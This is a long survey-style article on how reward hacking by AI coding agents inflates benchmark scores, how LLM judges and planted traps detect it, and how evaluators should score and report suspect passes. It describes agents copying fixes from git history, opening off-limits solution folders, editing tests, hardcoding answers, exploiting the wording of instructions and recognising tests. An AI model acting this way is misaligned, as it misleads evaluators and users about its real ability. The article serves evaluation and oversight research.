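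The intervals are narrow enough that chance can't explain the large changes. But Luo and colleagues warn against treating the rates as traits of the models, partly because access to git history and the network differed between runs. The difference in access matters because most of the recent fall came from agents making less use of answers they weren't meant to see, most of which were in the git history. Across all five benchmarks, these violations fell from 84 to 1 between the two later OpenAI models and from 33 to 7 between the two later Anthropic models.

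The rates also depend on what a benchmark leaves exposed. Fable 5's rate was 73% on SWE-Bench Pro but only 1.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

The violation rate covers only the tasks a model passes, so the set of tasks also changes between models. A model that stops copying may fail a task it would otherwise have passed, which removes that task from its rate. Fable 5 had violations on 24 (67%) of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, so this effect explains only about seven points of the fall to 11%. Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task, which gave more chances for a violation to be recorded than with Fable 5. This suggests that the earlier rise from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 was real under the recorded conditions.

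The choice of measure matters most for GPT-5.1 Codex. Its violation rate was 2%, but 30% of its passed tasks were unearned. Some of that difference may arise because the "unearned" label includes patches that change many unrelated files. Luo and colleagues describe such changes as a sign of poor discipline that does not by itself make a pass unearned, so the integrity gap they report may be somewhat too high.

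### CAISI's review

*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a simpler system built by CAISI. Three models check each transcript for a list of known kinds of cheating, plus an "other" category for anything new. Each model gives a confidence score from 1 to 10, explains its reasons and cites the relevant messages by number. CAISI reports a detection if the average confidence is at least 5.

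The judges also receive the original score and the intended solution, such as the reference patch. CAISI added the solution because its judges had been flagging honest work, especially in hacking challenges, where the answer can be hidden in many places. The judges were significantly more reliable after this change. An evaluator who adopts Scale AI's procedure should also give the judges the reference solution.

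CAISI recommends starting with judges that flag too much, such as every internet search or every pass that differs from the intended solution. People then review the flags and add examples of what does and doesn't count. This works better than starting with judges that have narrow criteria, because reviewers can discard false alarms but never see the cases that judges miss.

CAISI reported few successful cases on SWE-bench Verified after people had checked them. o3 copied two fixes, and o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks with code fitted to the tests. CAISI cautions that its tool may have missed others. The US agency and its UK counterpart now share their methods, and CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that other evaluators can use.

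A judge's explanation and its verdict can also conflict. *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish* describes an honest GPU kernel that a programmer submitted to a METR challenge. In its review, the judge called the kernel legitimate and found no evidence of reward hacking, but the system rejected it as a hack. Dubois and colleagues recommend asking for the explanation before the verdict, requiring references to specific lines, and using a fixed output format so that software can't misread the result.

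Line references help human reviewers, but they are often wrong. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) used 169 transcripts to test whether models could identify the exact commands that made up a hack. GPT-5.6 Sol found 69% of the hacking commands on average, but only 55% of the commands it flagged were part of a hack. Reviewers should also read the steps around a flagged command.

### Judges, held-out tests and file checks

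*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared three detectors on 154 difficult problems from LiveCodeBench, using three commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. The researchers held out 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem, and let the agents read and edit the rest.

| Detector | What it missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge reading the final code | Special cases written to satisfy a faulty test | Code that matched the tests' arbitrary number formats after solving the problem |
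| Held-out tests | Rough shortcuts that happened to pass every test | Honest code that was too slow or missed an unusual input |
| Check for edited test files | Stored answers in the program itself | Test files that Gemini deleted after its correct code had passed |

Fourteen programs passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven were reward hacks, three used shortcuts that did not solve the general problem, and four were honest attempts. Held-out tests are therefore useful for selecting programs to inspect, but a failure is weak evidence of cheating.

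The judges did better. On 308 solutions from Codex and Claude Code, GPT-5 caught 10 of 12 hacks and wrongly flagged about 1% of the honest solutions. Both hacks it missed were on problems with faulty or overly strict tests, where people could also disagree about what counted as cheating. On the other problems, GPT-4.1 and an older Claude model made no errors, but those problems contained only about four hacks. The researchers also mainly reviewed solutions that a detector had flagged, so any hack that every detector missed would count as honest work.

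### Detecting hacks by contrast

TRACE, a benchmark from Patronus AI, is much harder for judges. For *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote realistic conversations between a user and a coding agent, and software engineers reviewed them. The final set has 249 transcripts without reward hacks and 268 with them. The hacks are of 54 kinds, and many are deliberately subtle.

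The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it was given one transcript at a time and 63% when it was given several together. The larger groups let it compare a suspicious run with honest ones. Evaluators can do the same by giving a judge several attempts at the same task together, as long as they fit in the model's context.

These percentages are macro F1 scores, not the share of hacks that GPT-5.2 caught. Macro F1 accounts for both missed hacks and false alarms, and gives equal weight to the honest and hacked classes. With TRACE's mix of transcripts, a judge that never flagged anything would score about 33%, so 45% is poor. Every transcript that Claude Opus 4.5 flagged contained a hack, but it missed most of the hacks.

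Judges did best on mechanical hacks such as changed tests. They struggled when they had to understand what the user wanted, for instance when an agent raised a time limit instead of making slow code faster. Deshpande and colleagues found that judges often excused a hack because the user in the transcript had accepted it or because the agent had openly described the shortcut. A judge's instructions should therefore state that a pass obtained through a hack is not legitimate, even if the user accepted the hack or the agent disclosed it.

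### Planted traps and instructions not to cheat

Evaluators can detect one kind of cheating without a judge by planting off-limits files and logging any access to them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) added an "admin" folder to each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The folder contained the reference solution, the hidden tests and a note indicating that agents should not explore it, and software recorded any access to these files.

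Roth and colleagues used the trap to test whether telling agents not to cheat affects how often they cheat. Five models attempted every task with no added instruction and with each of four increasingly specific instructions. The table gives the share of completed runs in which the agent opened the trap.

| Added instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
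| None | 34.5% | 30.7% | 22.7% | 44.9% | 47.7% |
| Avoid unintended ways to solve the task | 15.9% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
| Do not exploit an information leak | 5.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 52.3% |
| Do not open solution or test files | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 3.4% | 7.0% |
| Do not read the admin folder | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 16.3% |

The general warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models. It is the most realistic of the four instructions, because an evaluator who knew about a specific leak would close it. Gemini opened the trap more often after the warning. With fewer than 90 runs in each condition, that increase could be chance, but the warning clearly did not help. In one transcript, Gemini's reasoning raised the possibility that using the reference solution might be the forbidden exploit, then concluded that it was a valid way to solve the problem.

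The exact wording of an instruction can also create loopholes. When told not to read the contents of the folder, GLM-5.2 reasoned in one run that it could still execute the files there.

A well-worded instruction also gives reviewers a clear rule to apply. CAISI once told agents in a hacking benchmark not to look up any additional details about a vulnerability, which ruled out reading the target's source code, something human researchers routinely do. The revised rule permits reading the source code but prohibits looking up published analyses and exploits. Clearer prompts like this one reduced false alarms from CAISI's judges.

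Roth and colleagues describe their rates as a lower limit on reward hacking because the trap records only one kind. However, the rates are not integrity gaps, because opening the trap does not prove that a pass depended on it. In one run without an added instruction, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user it had done so and offered to redo the task without them.

Cheating rates on the planted traps also don't predict how a model behaves on other tests. When the researchers ran four of the models on two other tests, all four cheated on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks in ImpossibleBench but on at most 2% of the tasks in EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 had the highest rate of the four on the planted traps and the lowest on ImpossibleBench.

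### Why studies disagree about judges

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest accuracy. The researchers gave a judge 40 transcripts with the task description and the score, but no records from the system that ran the evaluation. The judge was right 36% of the time, missing 65% of the hacks and wrongly flagging 62.5% of the honest runs. In a separate test, the full BenchShield system, which also uses those records, gave no verdict on 18 of 144 runs and judged 96% of the rest correctly.

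What the judge can see partly explains this. A transcript shows that an agent edited a test file, but may not show whether the harness restored the file before grading. Cheating was easier to judge in EvilGenie because each program was short and the evidence was usually in the code. Gabor and colleagues note that ImpossibleBench's judges also did much worse on SWE-bench than on short LiveCodeBench problems.

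The definition of cheating also matters. Most people would recognise a table of stored answers as a hack. TRACE also counts excessive comments and needlessly complex code as hacks, but some judges dismiss these as poor engineering, and a benchmark evaluator might agree.

The choice of cases affects the result. Scale AI's 31 out of 31 excludes every case on which its reviewers disagreed, while other studies concentrate on difficult cases. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs. In a check of 25 cases that focused on disagreements, each judge matched the human label on only 19. The researchers say this check is not an unbiased estimate of accuracy.

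An evaluator needs to test a judge on a sample of their own transcripts, labelled by people who have not seen the judge's verdicts, rather than rely on the most favourable study. The sample should include runs the judge did not flag, because any hacks it missed will be among them. If reviewers read 60 randomly chosen unflagged passes and find no hacks, the true rate among unflagged passes could still be about 5%.

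### How often a flag is right

Even an accurate judge produces many false alarms when cheating is rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs, and an evaluator uses it on 1,000 runs:

| | 5% of runs are hacks | 50% of runs are hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks caught | 45 of 50 | 450 of 500 |
| Honest runs flagged | 47.5 of 950 | 25 of 500 |
| Share of flags that are right | 49% | 95% |

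In general, if a share *h* of runs are hacks, and the judge catches a share *c* of hacks and flags a share *f* of honest runs, the share of its flags that are right is

*ch* / (*ch* + *f*(1 − *h*))

These example rates are realistic. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tested four judges on 1,577 coding runs. The best, Kimi K2.5, caught 87% of the hacks and flagged 4.7% of the honest runs. The published figures imply that about 37% of the runs were hacks, so about 91% of Kimi's flags were correct. On a benchmark where only 5% of runs were hacks, about half of its flags would be correct. DeepSeek V4 Flash caught almost as many hacks but flagged 11% of the honest runs, so about 29% of its flags would be correct on that same benchmark.

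The share of runs flagged is therefore a poor estimate of how common cheating is. In the 5% case above, the judge flags 9.25% of runs, nearly twice the true rate. An evaluator who has measured *c* and *f* can correct for this:

*h* = (share flagged − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

Here that gives (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 5%. The correction is unreliable when the share flagged is close to *f*, because a small error in *f* then greatly changes the result.

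Sending every flag to a second judge can remove many false alarms. If the second judge had the same error rates as the first but made its mistakes independently, about 94% of the flags both upheld would be correct in the 5% case, though together they would catch only 81% of the hacks. Real judges don't err independently. On TRACE, the three best models gave the same answer about 91% of the time despite their low scores, so a similar judge will often repeat the first one's mistake. One way to get a less similar opinion is to ask the second judge to argue against the first verdict, as Scale AI does. Human review is still necessary when a flag would change a published result.

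### What reviewers can miss

Human and model reviewers find mainly what they know to look for. CAISI's "other" category and Scale AI's practice of judging every pass allow reviewers to flag unexpected behavior, but a judge still needs some reason to find an unfamiliar action suspicious. Checks that don't use the transcript can help. For example, rerunning the benchmark in a stricter harness, as Cursor did, can reveal copying that reviewers missed.

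Agents may also recognise that they are being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from evaluations or real use. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model scored highest. These results show how well models can tell the difference when asked, but not whether they consider it while working.

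Some evidence suggests that models can recognise when they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an Anthropic report that found internal signs of a model recognising an evaluation in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with under 1% of real conversations. A model that recognises a test might behave better because it expects someone to check, or cheat more freely because it expects no real consequences. A folder of answers labelled "admin" could make a task look like a test, so a model that leaves the folder alone may still take a similar shortcut in a user's project.

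## Deciding what a suspect pass counts for

Once reviewers have established that a pass is unearned, the evaluator has to decide whether to score it as a failure, drop the task, rerun the task in a sealed environment, or publish two scores. The choice can change a model's score by more than the difference between competing models' scores.

### How far the rules differ

Suppose an agent passes 400 of 500 tasks, and reviewers find that 60 of the passes are unearned. The evaluator blocks the agent's access to the answers and reruns those 60 tasks, and the agent solves 30 of them.

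| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the passes in | 400 of 500 | 80% |
| Drop the 60 tasks | 340 of 440 | 77.3% |
| Rerun the 60 tasks | 370 of 500 | 74% |
| Score the 60 passes as failures | 340 of 500 | 68% |

Scoring the suspect passes as failures gives the number of tasks the agent solved honestly in that run. That number understates what the agent can do, because it could solve half of the 60 tasks by itself.

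Dropping the 60 tasks amounts to assuming that the agent would have solved about 46 of them, the same rate as on the other 440. It actually solved 30. If agents copy more often on tasks they find hard, dropping those tasks will usually inflate their scores.

The rules also create different incentives. An agent that never copied and solved the same 30 tasks would have scored 74%. Compared with that score, copying raises the result by 3.3 points under the dropping rule and lowers it by 6 points under the failure rule. With a rerun, the agent scores 74% whether or not it copied.

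A harsher option is to subtract an extra pass for every exploit, as some exams subtract marks for wrong guesses. The agent would then score 56%. The penalty might discourage developers from tolerating cheating, but the score would no longer measure how many tasks the agent can do.

Dropping tasks can also distort comparisons between agents. Suppose a second agent honestly solves 380 of the 500 tasks (76%), including 55 of the 60 that the first agent copied. If the evaluator drops those 60 tasks for both agents, the second agent's score falls to 73.9% and it trails the first by more than three points. After a rerun instead, the second agent leads by two points. Dropping the tasks for the first agent alone would avoid penalising the second, but the two scores would then cover different tasks.

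A rerun is imperfect too because luck affects its result, so several reruns are better than one. If the agent has an even chance of solving each of the 60 tasks, luck alone could move its score by about 1.5 points in either direction. Dan and colleagues found that differences between runs on the same task accounted for 65% of the variation in results across their nine combinations of model and scaffold.

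Rerunning the whole benchmark in the sealed environment also removes copied fixes that the reviewers missed, and gives the agent a fair chance to pass tasks it failed the first time. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues spent an average of $2.90 per task on their Claude Code runs, or about $1,900 for all 642 tasks, which a large AI company can easily afford.

### The 351 copied fixes

The choice of rule matters far more for the frontier model whose copying led the V2 team to close the network. Of its 351 copied passes, 237 held up with GitHub blocked. The benchmark then had 731 tasks, so the two main rules give very different corrections:

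- Scoring all 351 passes as failures lowers the score by 351 ÷ 731, or 48.0 points.
- Counting the 237 that held up lowers it by 114 ÷ 731, or 15.6 points.

Dropping the tasks would leave only 380, barely half of the benchmark.

The 15.6-point correction is the better guide to ability, though it is not exact. Blocking GitHub doesn't block other copies of a fix, so some of the 237 passes may still have been unearned, and some of the 114 losses may have been bad luck. Dan and colleagues don't name the model or give its original total, so readers can't calculate the corrected score.

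The 48-point figure is still worth publishing because it shows how much of the original score came from copied work. A reader deciding whether to trust the agent without supervision may care more about that than about the agent's ability. Readers can judge both if the original score, the number of unearned passes and the rerun score are all published. Jain did much of this for Cursor by giving standard and strict scores side by side. Jain also declined to treat the standard SWE-Bench Pro score of Cursor's own model as reliable.

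### Fitting the rule to the fault

No single rule suits every kind of unearned pass.

**Copied fixes** require a new attempt in a sealed environment. Regrading the old patch wouldn't show whether the model can solve the task itself, because a copied fix usually works.

When an agent **tampers with something outside its patch**, the patch needs a new grade, not a new attempt. The code may still be correct, and grading it in a clean container will show whether it is, though flaky tests can still make that grade wrong. When the grades from the agent's sandbox and the clean container differ, Dan and colleagues grade the patch twice more in clean containers and accept the majority result.

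**Code that only fits the tests** should count as a failure. The agent had a fair chance to do the task and submitted code that does not do it. A rerun would give it a second attempt, which agents that fail honestly do not get.

The evaluator should remove **faulty tasks** for every system in the comparison, and should look for faults in tasks that agents passed as well as those they failed. Removing only the tasks that a favoured model failed would raise its score even if the model hadn't cheated.

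Crashes also need a rule. In their comparison of scaffolds, Dan and colleagues allowed one more attempt when a run had not passed and had either reached the time limit or been stopped by the infrastructure. They applied this rule to all nine combinations and never replaced a pass. The rule favours systems that often run out of time, since only failures get another chance, but readers can allow for this bias because the researchers disclosed the rule.

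Sometimes reviewers can't agree whether a pass is unearned. If they had confirmed 40 of the 60 cases in the example as unearned and still disputed 20, the evaluator could report a score of 68% to 72% under the failure rule instead of ruling on each disputed case. An evaluator can also show how the score changes under stricter standards. *Section 6*, a set of outside notes on Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic did this for memorised answers. Anthropic plotted SWE-bench pass rates at a range of filter thresholds, and Mythos Preview led the other models throughout.

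Evaluators should choose their rule before they see the results. Otherwise they can pick the one that gives the most convenient number.

### What AI companies say they do

In an April 2026 online discussion of the Berkeley team's benchmark exploits, an OpenAI employee wrote that the company applies search blocklists, closes loopholes and reads model outputs to catch hacks it had not anticipated. The employee argued that OpenAI could skip this work and report higher scores that comply with the reference implementation but don't reflect value to users. The employee thought other laboratories behaved similarly and cited Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an example.

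That card, from February 2026, supports the claim for one benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, which is not a coding benchmark. When Sonnet 4.6 took the exam with web access, Anthropic had another model read every transcript and flag any in which Sonnet appeared to have found answers online. People reviewed the flagged transcripts, and Anthropic scored the confirmed cases as incorrect.

Anthropic used two different rules in a later correction to the card. In March 2026 an improved detector found more leaked answers on BrowseComp, which has 1,266 questions:

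- For the single-agent score, Anthropic marked nine more answers as incorrect without rerunning them. The score fell from 74.72% to 74.01%.
- For the multi-agent score, it blocked the leaks and reran 11 questions, and five answers remained correct. The score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

The choice of rule barely affects the score here because so few answers are suspect. Scoring all 11 as incorrect would have lowered the multi-agent score by about 0.9 points instead of 0.55. Anthropic rechecked only its best single-agent setting, so scores for the lower settings may still include leaked answers.

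Anthropic describes no such review in the card's sections on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. It refers readers to an earlier card for how it handles contaminated training data, and discusses reward hacking in coding separately, in its alignment assessment. For Terminal-Bench, it gives the scaffold, the type of machine, the memory limits and the number of runs. For SWE-bench Verified, it reports 10 trials in the main text but 25 in a footnote.

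OpenAI also discloses more about its benchmark settings than about how it reviews results. *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 model announcement, includes the full text of a prompt that the company added for FrontierCode, with instructions to follow the project's conventions and avoid unnecessary test files. OpenAI states that it did not optimise this prompt for the benchmark and that the prompt resembles part of the one in its Codex product. The announcement gives neither a network policy nor a review method for its coding benchmarks.

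Google reports some of its coding scores with the conditions that produced them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, a model card from May 2026, reports 76.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the Terminus-2 scaffold and 55.1% on SWE-Bench Pro with a single attempt. The accompanying methods note, *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation*, separates results that Google computed from those it took from an outside leaderboard. In August, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* reported 43.6% on FrontierCode and 65.3% on DeepSWE and again referred readers to a separate page for the methods.

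Companies often copy their rivals' scores instead of measuring them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* uses other developers' own figures by default, and Digital Applied (2026) reports that Anthropic did the same in its card for Fable 5. One table can therefore combine scores from companies that treat suspect passes differently, and a company that removes unearned passes may look worse than one that leaves them in.

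### The case for scepticism

The employee's account is useful inside testimony, but outsiders can't check it without the transcripts, the judges' verdicts and the grade for each task, which companies rarely publish for their headline scores. For example, Digital Applied gives Anthropic's published SWE-Bench Pro score for Fable 5 as 80%. Luo and colleagues found violations in most of the Fable 5 passes they compared, but Anthropic's runs may have had different network rules, so readers can't tell how many similar passes the 80% includes.

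Companies also benefit from high scores, which appear in product announcements and influence buyers. But they use the same results themselves. OpenAI says its evaluations inform safety and deployment decisions, and that flawed ones can misdirect its research. Companies therefore have a good reason to find out the true score, but a weaker reason to publish it.

Anthropic lowered two of its own scores after publication, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, which is some evidence of candour. But both of Anthropic's corrections were smaller than one point, so they don't show how a company would act if an honest correction lowered its score by 15 points and lost it the lead.

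A company can also raise a score without any exploit by trying many versions and publishing the best result. The OpenAI employee acknowledged that a company could test 100 checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) or secretly tune prompts. The employee described OpenAI's conduct as trustworthy but conceded that some bias from testing several models is unavoidable and hard to correct.

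If five equally good checkpoints each have an 80% chance of solving every one of 500 tasks, the best of the five will score about 82% on average. Averaging ten runs of each checkpoint would cut this expected gain from luck from two points to about 0.7. Real gains from luck are usually smaller, because agents pass some tasks every time and fail others every time. Gains from tuning can be larger, because better prompts and settings change what the agent does.

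Public documents contain several examples of such choices:

- OpenAI reports the maximum score at any effort setting, so different rows of its table may reflect different settings.
- Anthropic ran Sonnet 4.6 on BrowseComp with its thinking mode off because the model did better that way. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, its main table shows the maximum-effort score of 58.3%, although a lower setting had reached 60.42%.
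- A prompt that told Sonnet 4.6 to use its tools more than 100 times if possible, and to write its own tests first, raised its SWE-bench Verified score from 79.6% to 80.2%. Anthropic kept the lower figure as the headline.
- In 2025, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* described a SWE-bench scaffold that produced several attempts and used the model's own judgement to score them again.

None of this is cheating, and a user could copy most of it. But readers know about these choices because the companies disclosed them, and readers cannot tell how many other versions a company tried and did not report.

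Whether reporting the best version's score is misleading depends on what the score is for. In its tests for dangerous capabilities, Anthropic considers the highest score from any version of the model, because underestimating a risk is worse than overestimating it. That score would be too high for a buyer, who will get only the released version. Anthropic says it ran the card's other evaluations on the released model unless noted otherwise.

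If a company reports how many passes it flagged as suspect but not how it scored them, readers may not know how to adjust the result. Reports on alignment tests can have the same problem. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 recognised a test and let this influence a choice, but gives little indication of how its behaviour changed.

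### Clarifying questions and other hard cases

Some changes make a benchmark fairer and also raise the score. The OpenAI employee gave the example of a model that asks a useful question before starting work. Most coding benchmarks have nobody to answer, so a model that stops and waits submits no patch and fails. The rules may never have prohibited questions, and it is unclear whether telling the model not to ask any is cheating.

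One argument for telling the model that nobody will reply is that a silent harness is unlike a real user, so failing the model for asking a sensible question is weak evidence of how well it programs. The instruction also only describes the model's situation, much as the V2 team did when it told agents that they had no network access.

The argument against the instruction is that users sometimes leave out important details, and asking about them is part of the job. An agent that guesses at them may build the wrong thing. A score obtained with the instruction measures how well the agent works alone, and the agent might behave differently in the product customers buy.

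The instruction is reasonable if the evaluator gives it to every system and publishes the wording. It should describe the environment without hinting at what the tests check. For example, the evaluator can write "No one will answer questions, so state your assumptions and continue," but should not tell systems to use the function names that the hidden tests expect.

A better long-term solution is to let the agent ask about missing requirements. Anthropic describes τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which agents talk to simulated users. A coding benchmark could likewise include a simulated user who knows the missing requirements, but the evaluator would have to stop that user from revealing the solution. Product design may also make the problem less common. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can ask a question in Codex and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If no reply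 comes, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits on consequential decisions.

Safety systems can also make a score hard to interpret. Digital Applied reports that in 20.9% of Fable 5's Terminal-Bench trials, a safety refusal caused the older Opus 4.8 to take over partway through. The resulting score describes the product fairly, since a customer would get the same substitution, but it is a poor measure of Fable 5 alone. The evaluator should say whether the score is for the product or the model, and how often the substitution occurred.

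Time and turn limits can also affect scores. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on a test of recent browser vulnerabilities with a limit of 300 turns, and 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Lifting a limit that customers don't face can make a result more realistic, but it also changes the test, so the new score isn't comparable with scores from runs that kept the limit.

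### What a published score should state

A reader needs enough information to repeat the run and to recalculate the score under a different rule.

| Item | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark and harness version | Version numbers, number of tasks, and any changes to tasks or grading | SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks in its original version and 642 in V2 |
| Network policy | What the agent could reach in each phase, and whether web tools were on | Opus 4.8 lost 14.1 points on SWE-Bench Pro in Cursor's strict harness |
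| Scaffold and settings | Scaffold version, added prompts, effort setting, and limits on time, turns and tokens | Sonnet 4.6's BrowseComp score rose from 64.69% to 74.01% when its token limit rose from 1 million to 10 million |
| Attempts | Runs per task, whether the score is an average or the best, the rule for repeat runs, and how many checkpoints and settings the developer tried | Choosing the best of several equal versions raises the score |
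| Review method | Who or what read the transcripts, how many they read, and the judge's measured error rates | A judge that misses copied fixes leaves them in the score |
| Exclusions and scoring rule | Which tasks the evaluator left out, how many passes were unearned, and how they counted | The same run can score anywhere from 68% to 80% |

Exclusions can be reasonable when the evaluator explains them. Anthropic reports only two of τ²-bench's three sections because the benchmark's maintainers had not yet fixed loopholes in the third. Readers can judge that reason for themselves, which they couldn't do if they saw only a single unexplained average.

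The V2 release is a good model for the rest. Dan and colleagues give the exact version of each scaffold and the 50-minute limit per task. They also release 5,778 transcripts from their scaffold comparison and, for every task, the grades from both the agent's sandbox and the clean container. Anyone who disagrees with their rules can apply different ones to the same grades. A company may have to keep private tasks and transcripts secret, but it can still let an independent evaluator inspect them or publish the counts.

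For the agent in the opening example, a short statement could cover most of this:

> The model passed 370 of 500 tasks (74.0%) on benchmark version 2.1, using the standard scaffold at high effort, with one attempt per task and a 50-minute limit. The first run had open network access and scored 80.0%. Two model judges read all 400 passing transcripts, and people confirmed that 60 passes were unearned. We reran those 60 tasks once with network access limited to the model endpoint, and 30 passed. We excluded no tasks and tested no other checkpoints or prompts.

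## Would maintainers accept the code?

A project's maintainers (the developers who decide what goes into it) may refuse to merge an agent's code even if it does the task and passes the benchmark without cheating. For example, the code may spread a small fix over a dozen files. Transcript review will rarely reveal this, because the agent did nothing improper. Asking maintainers is the direct way to find out how often it happens.

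### METR's maintainer study

In March 2026, METR had four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 AI-written changes. Two of them maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one the documentation tool Sphinx and one pytest. The study covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The changes came from Epoch AI's runs of five models: an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

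The maintainers reviewed each change on GitHub, as they would a real pull request, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written it. They either accepted the change or requested revisions, gave their main reason for any refusal, and estimated how close the change was to being mergeable. For its main analysis, METR sent them only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests and counted the rest as refused. This could be unfair to the models, since some of the tests reject correct work. But when METR checked 31 failing patches on 27 tasks, it found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

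Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR measured how often these maintainers would accept good human work. It gave them 47 of the benchmark's reference solutions, all of which the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68%.

METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by the human one:

normalised merge rate = model's merge rate ÷ 68%

If maintainers would merge a model's changes on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%, because they would merge 68% of the developers' fixes that the projects actually accepted. Test scores don't need this adjustment because every reference solution passes the tests.

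The normalised merge rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without normalisation, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers would have merged their work on about 23%, or 33% after normalisation. METR's summary is that maintainers would refuse roughly half of the passing changes, even after the adjustment.

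The baseline is the least certain part of this calculation. With only 47 human changes, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 15 and 29 points. Some maintainers may also have accepted a human change more readily because they recognised it as an old fix from their own project, which would make the models look worse by comparison.

### Why the maintainers refused

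METR sorted the refusals into code quality problems, damage to other code, failures of core functionality, and refusals with no recorded reason. Code quality problems include verbose code and code that ignores the project's standards. A failure of core functionality means the change did not properly resolve the issue, so at least some of these refusals were for wrong code that had passed weak tests, and those refusals belong in the integrity gap.

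The reasons patches failed varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't solve the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many tasks that had previously failed the tests failed only on code quality, and Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved that quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

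Some of METR's choices favoured the agents. It removed leftover debugging files from their patches and told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, though many projects would insist on having tests. Other conditions were harder than in real life, since the maintainers could not run the project's usual automatic checks.

### The level is firm and the trend is not

The gap appears in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest changes, so the last figure may partly reflect that person's strictness. METR also tried a looser standard, counting any change that a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met this standard, but the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

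METR also found that merge rates were rising more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year. The standard error is 5.5, so the difference could be due to chance. When METR kept only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in scikit-learn merge rates rose faster than test scores. The study is therefore good evidence that test scores overstated how much of these models' work was ready to merge, but poor evidence that this overstatement was growing.

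Subtracting the 24 points from a current model's score would be a mistake, because the newest model in the study was Sonnet 4.5 and later models fail the tests on a different set of tasks. Each agent also had only one attempt. Human contributors usually revise and resubmit their code after a review, and many of the rejections over style look easy to fix that way. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of mergeable work, and thinks better prompts could resolve many of the quality problems. OpenAI tried this for FrontierCode by adding a prompt that tells the model to follow the project's conventions.

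### How FrontierCode grades a change

Cognition's FrontierCode asks maintainers to write down their standards once, so that software can apply them to any number of agents, because having maintainers review every run would be slow and expensive. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which had 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 developers built tasks from projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. The agent gets a short request and the project's general guidelines, which is about as much information as a human contributor would have.

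The grader combines several kinds of check:

| What it checks | How |
|---|---|
| The change works | Runs hidden tests on the agent's code |
| The change works, on open-ended tasks | A language model first adapts the tests or the code, for example to match function names, and then the tests run |
| The project still builds and follows its style rules | Runs the project's own commands |
| The agent's own tests are useful | Runs them on the old code, where they must fail |
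| The change is no larger than necessary | Limits the files and lines it may touch |
| The code is well designed and readable | A language model compares it with a written criterion |

Each criterion is either a blocker, meaning the maintainer would refuse a change that fails it, or a non-blocker, such as a style preference. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

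The published score is therefore not a merge rate. If an agent clears every blocker on six of ten tasks and meets 80% of the weighted criteria on those six, its pass rate is 60% but its score is 48%. Since no task can score more than 100%, the score never exceeds the pass rate.

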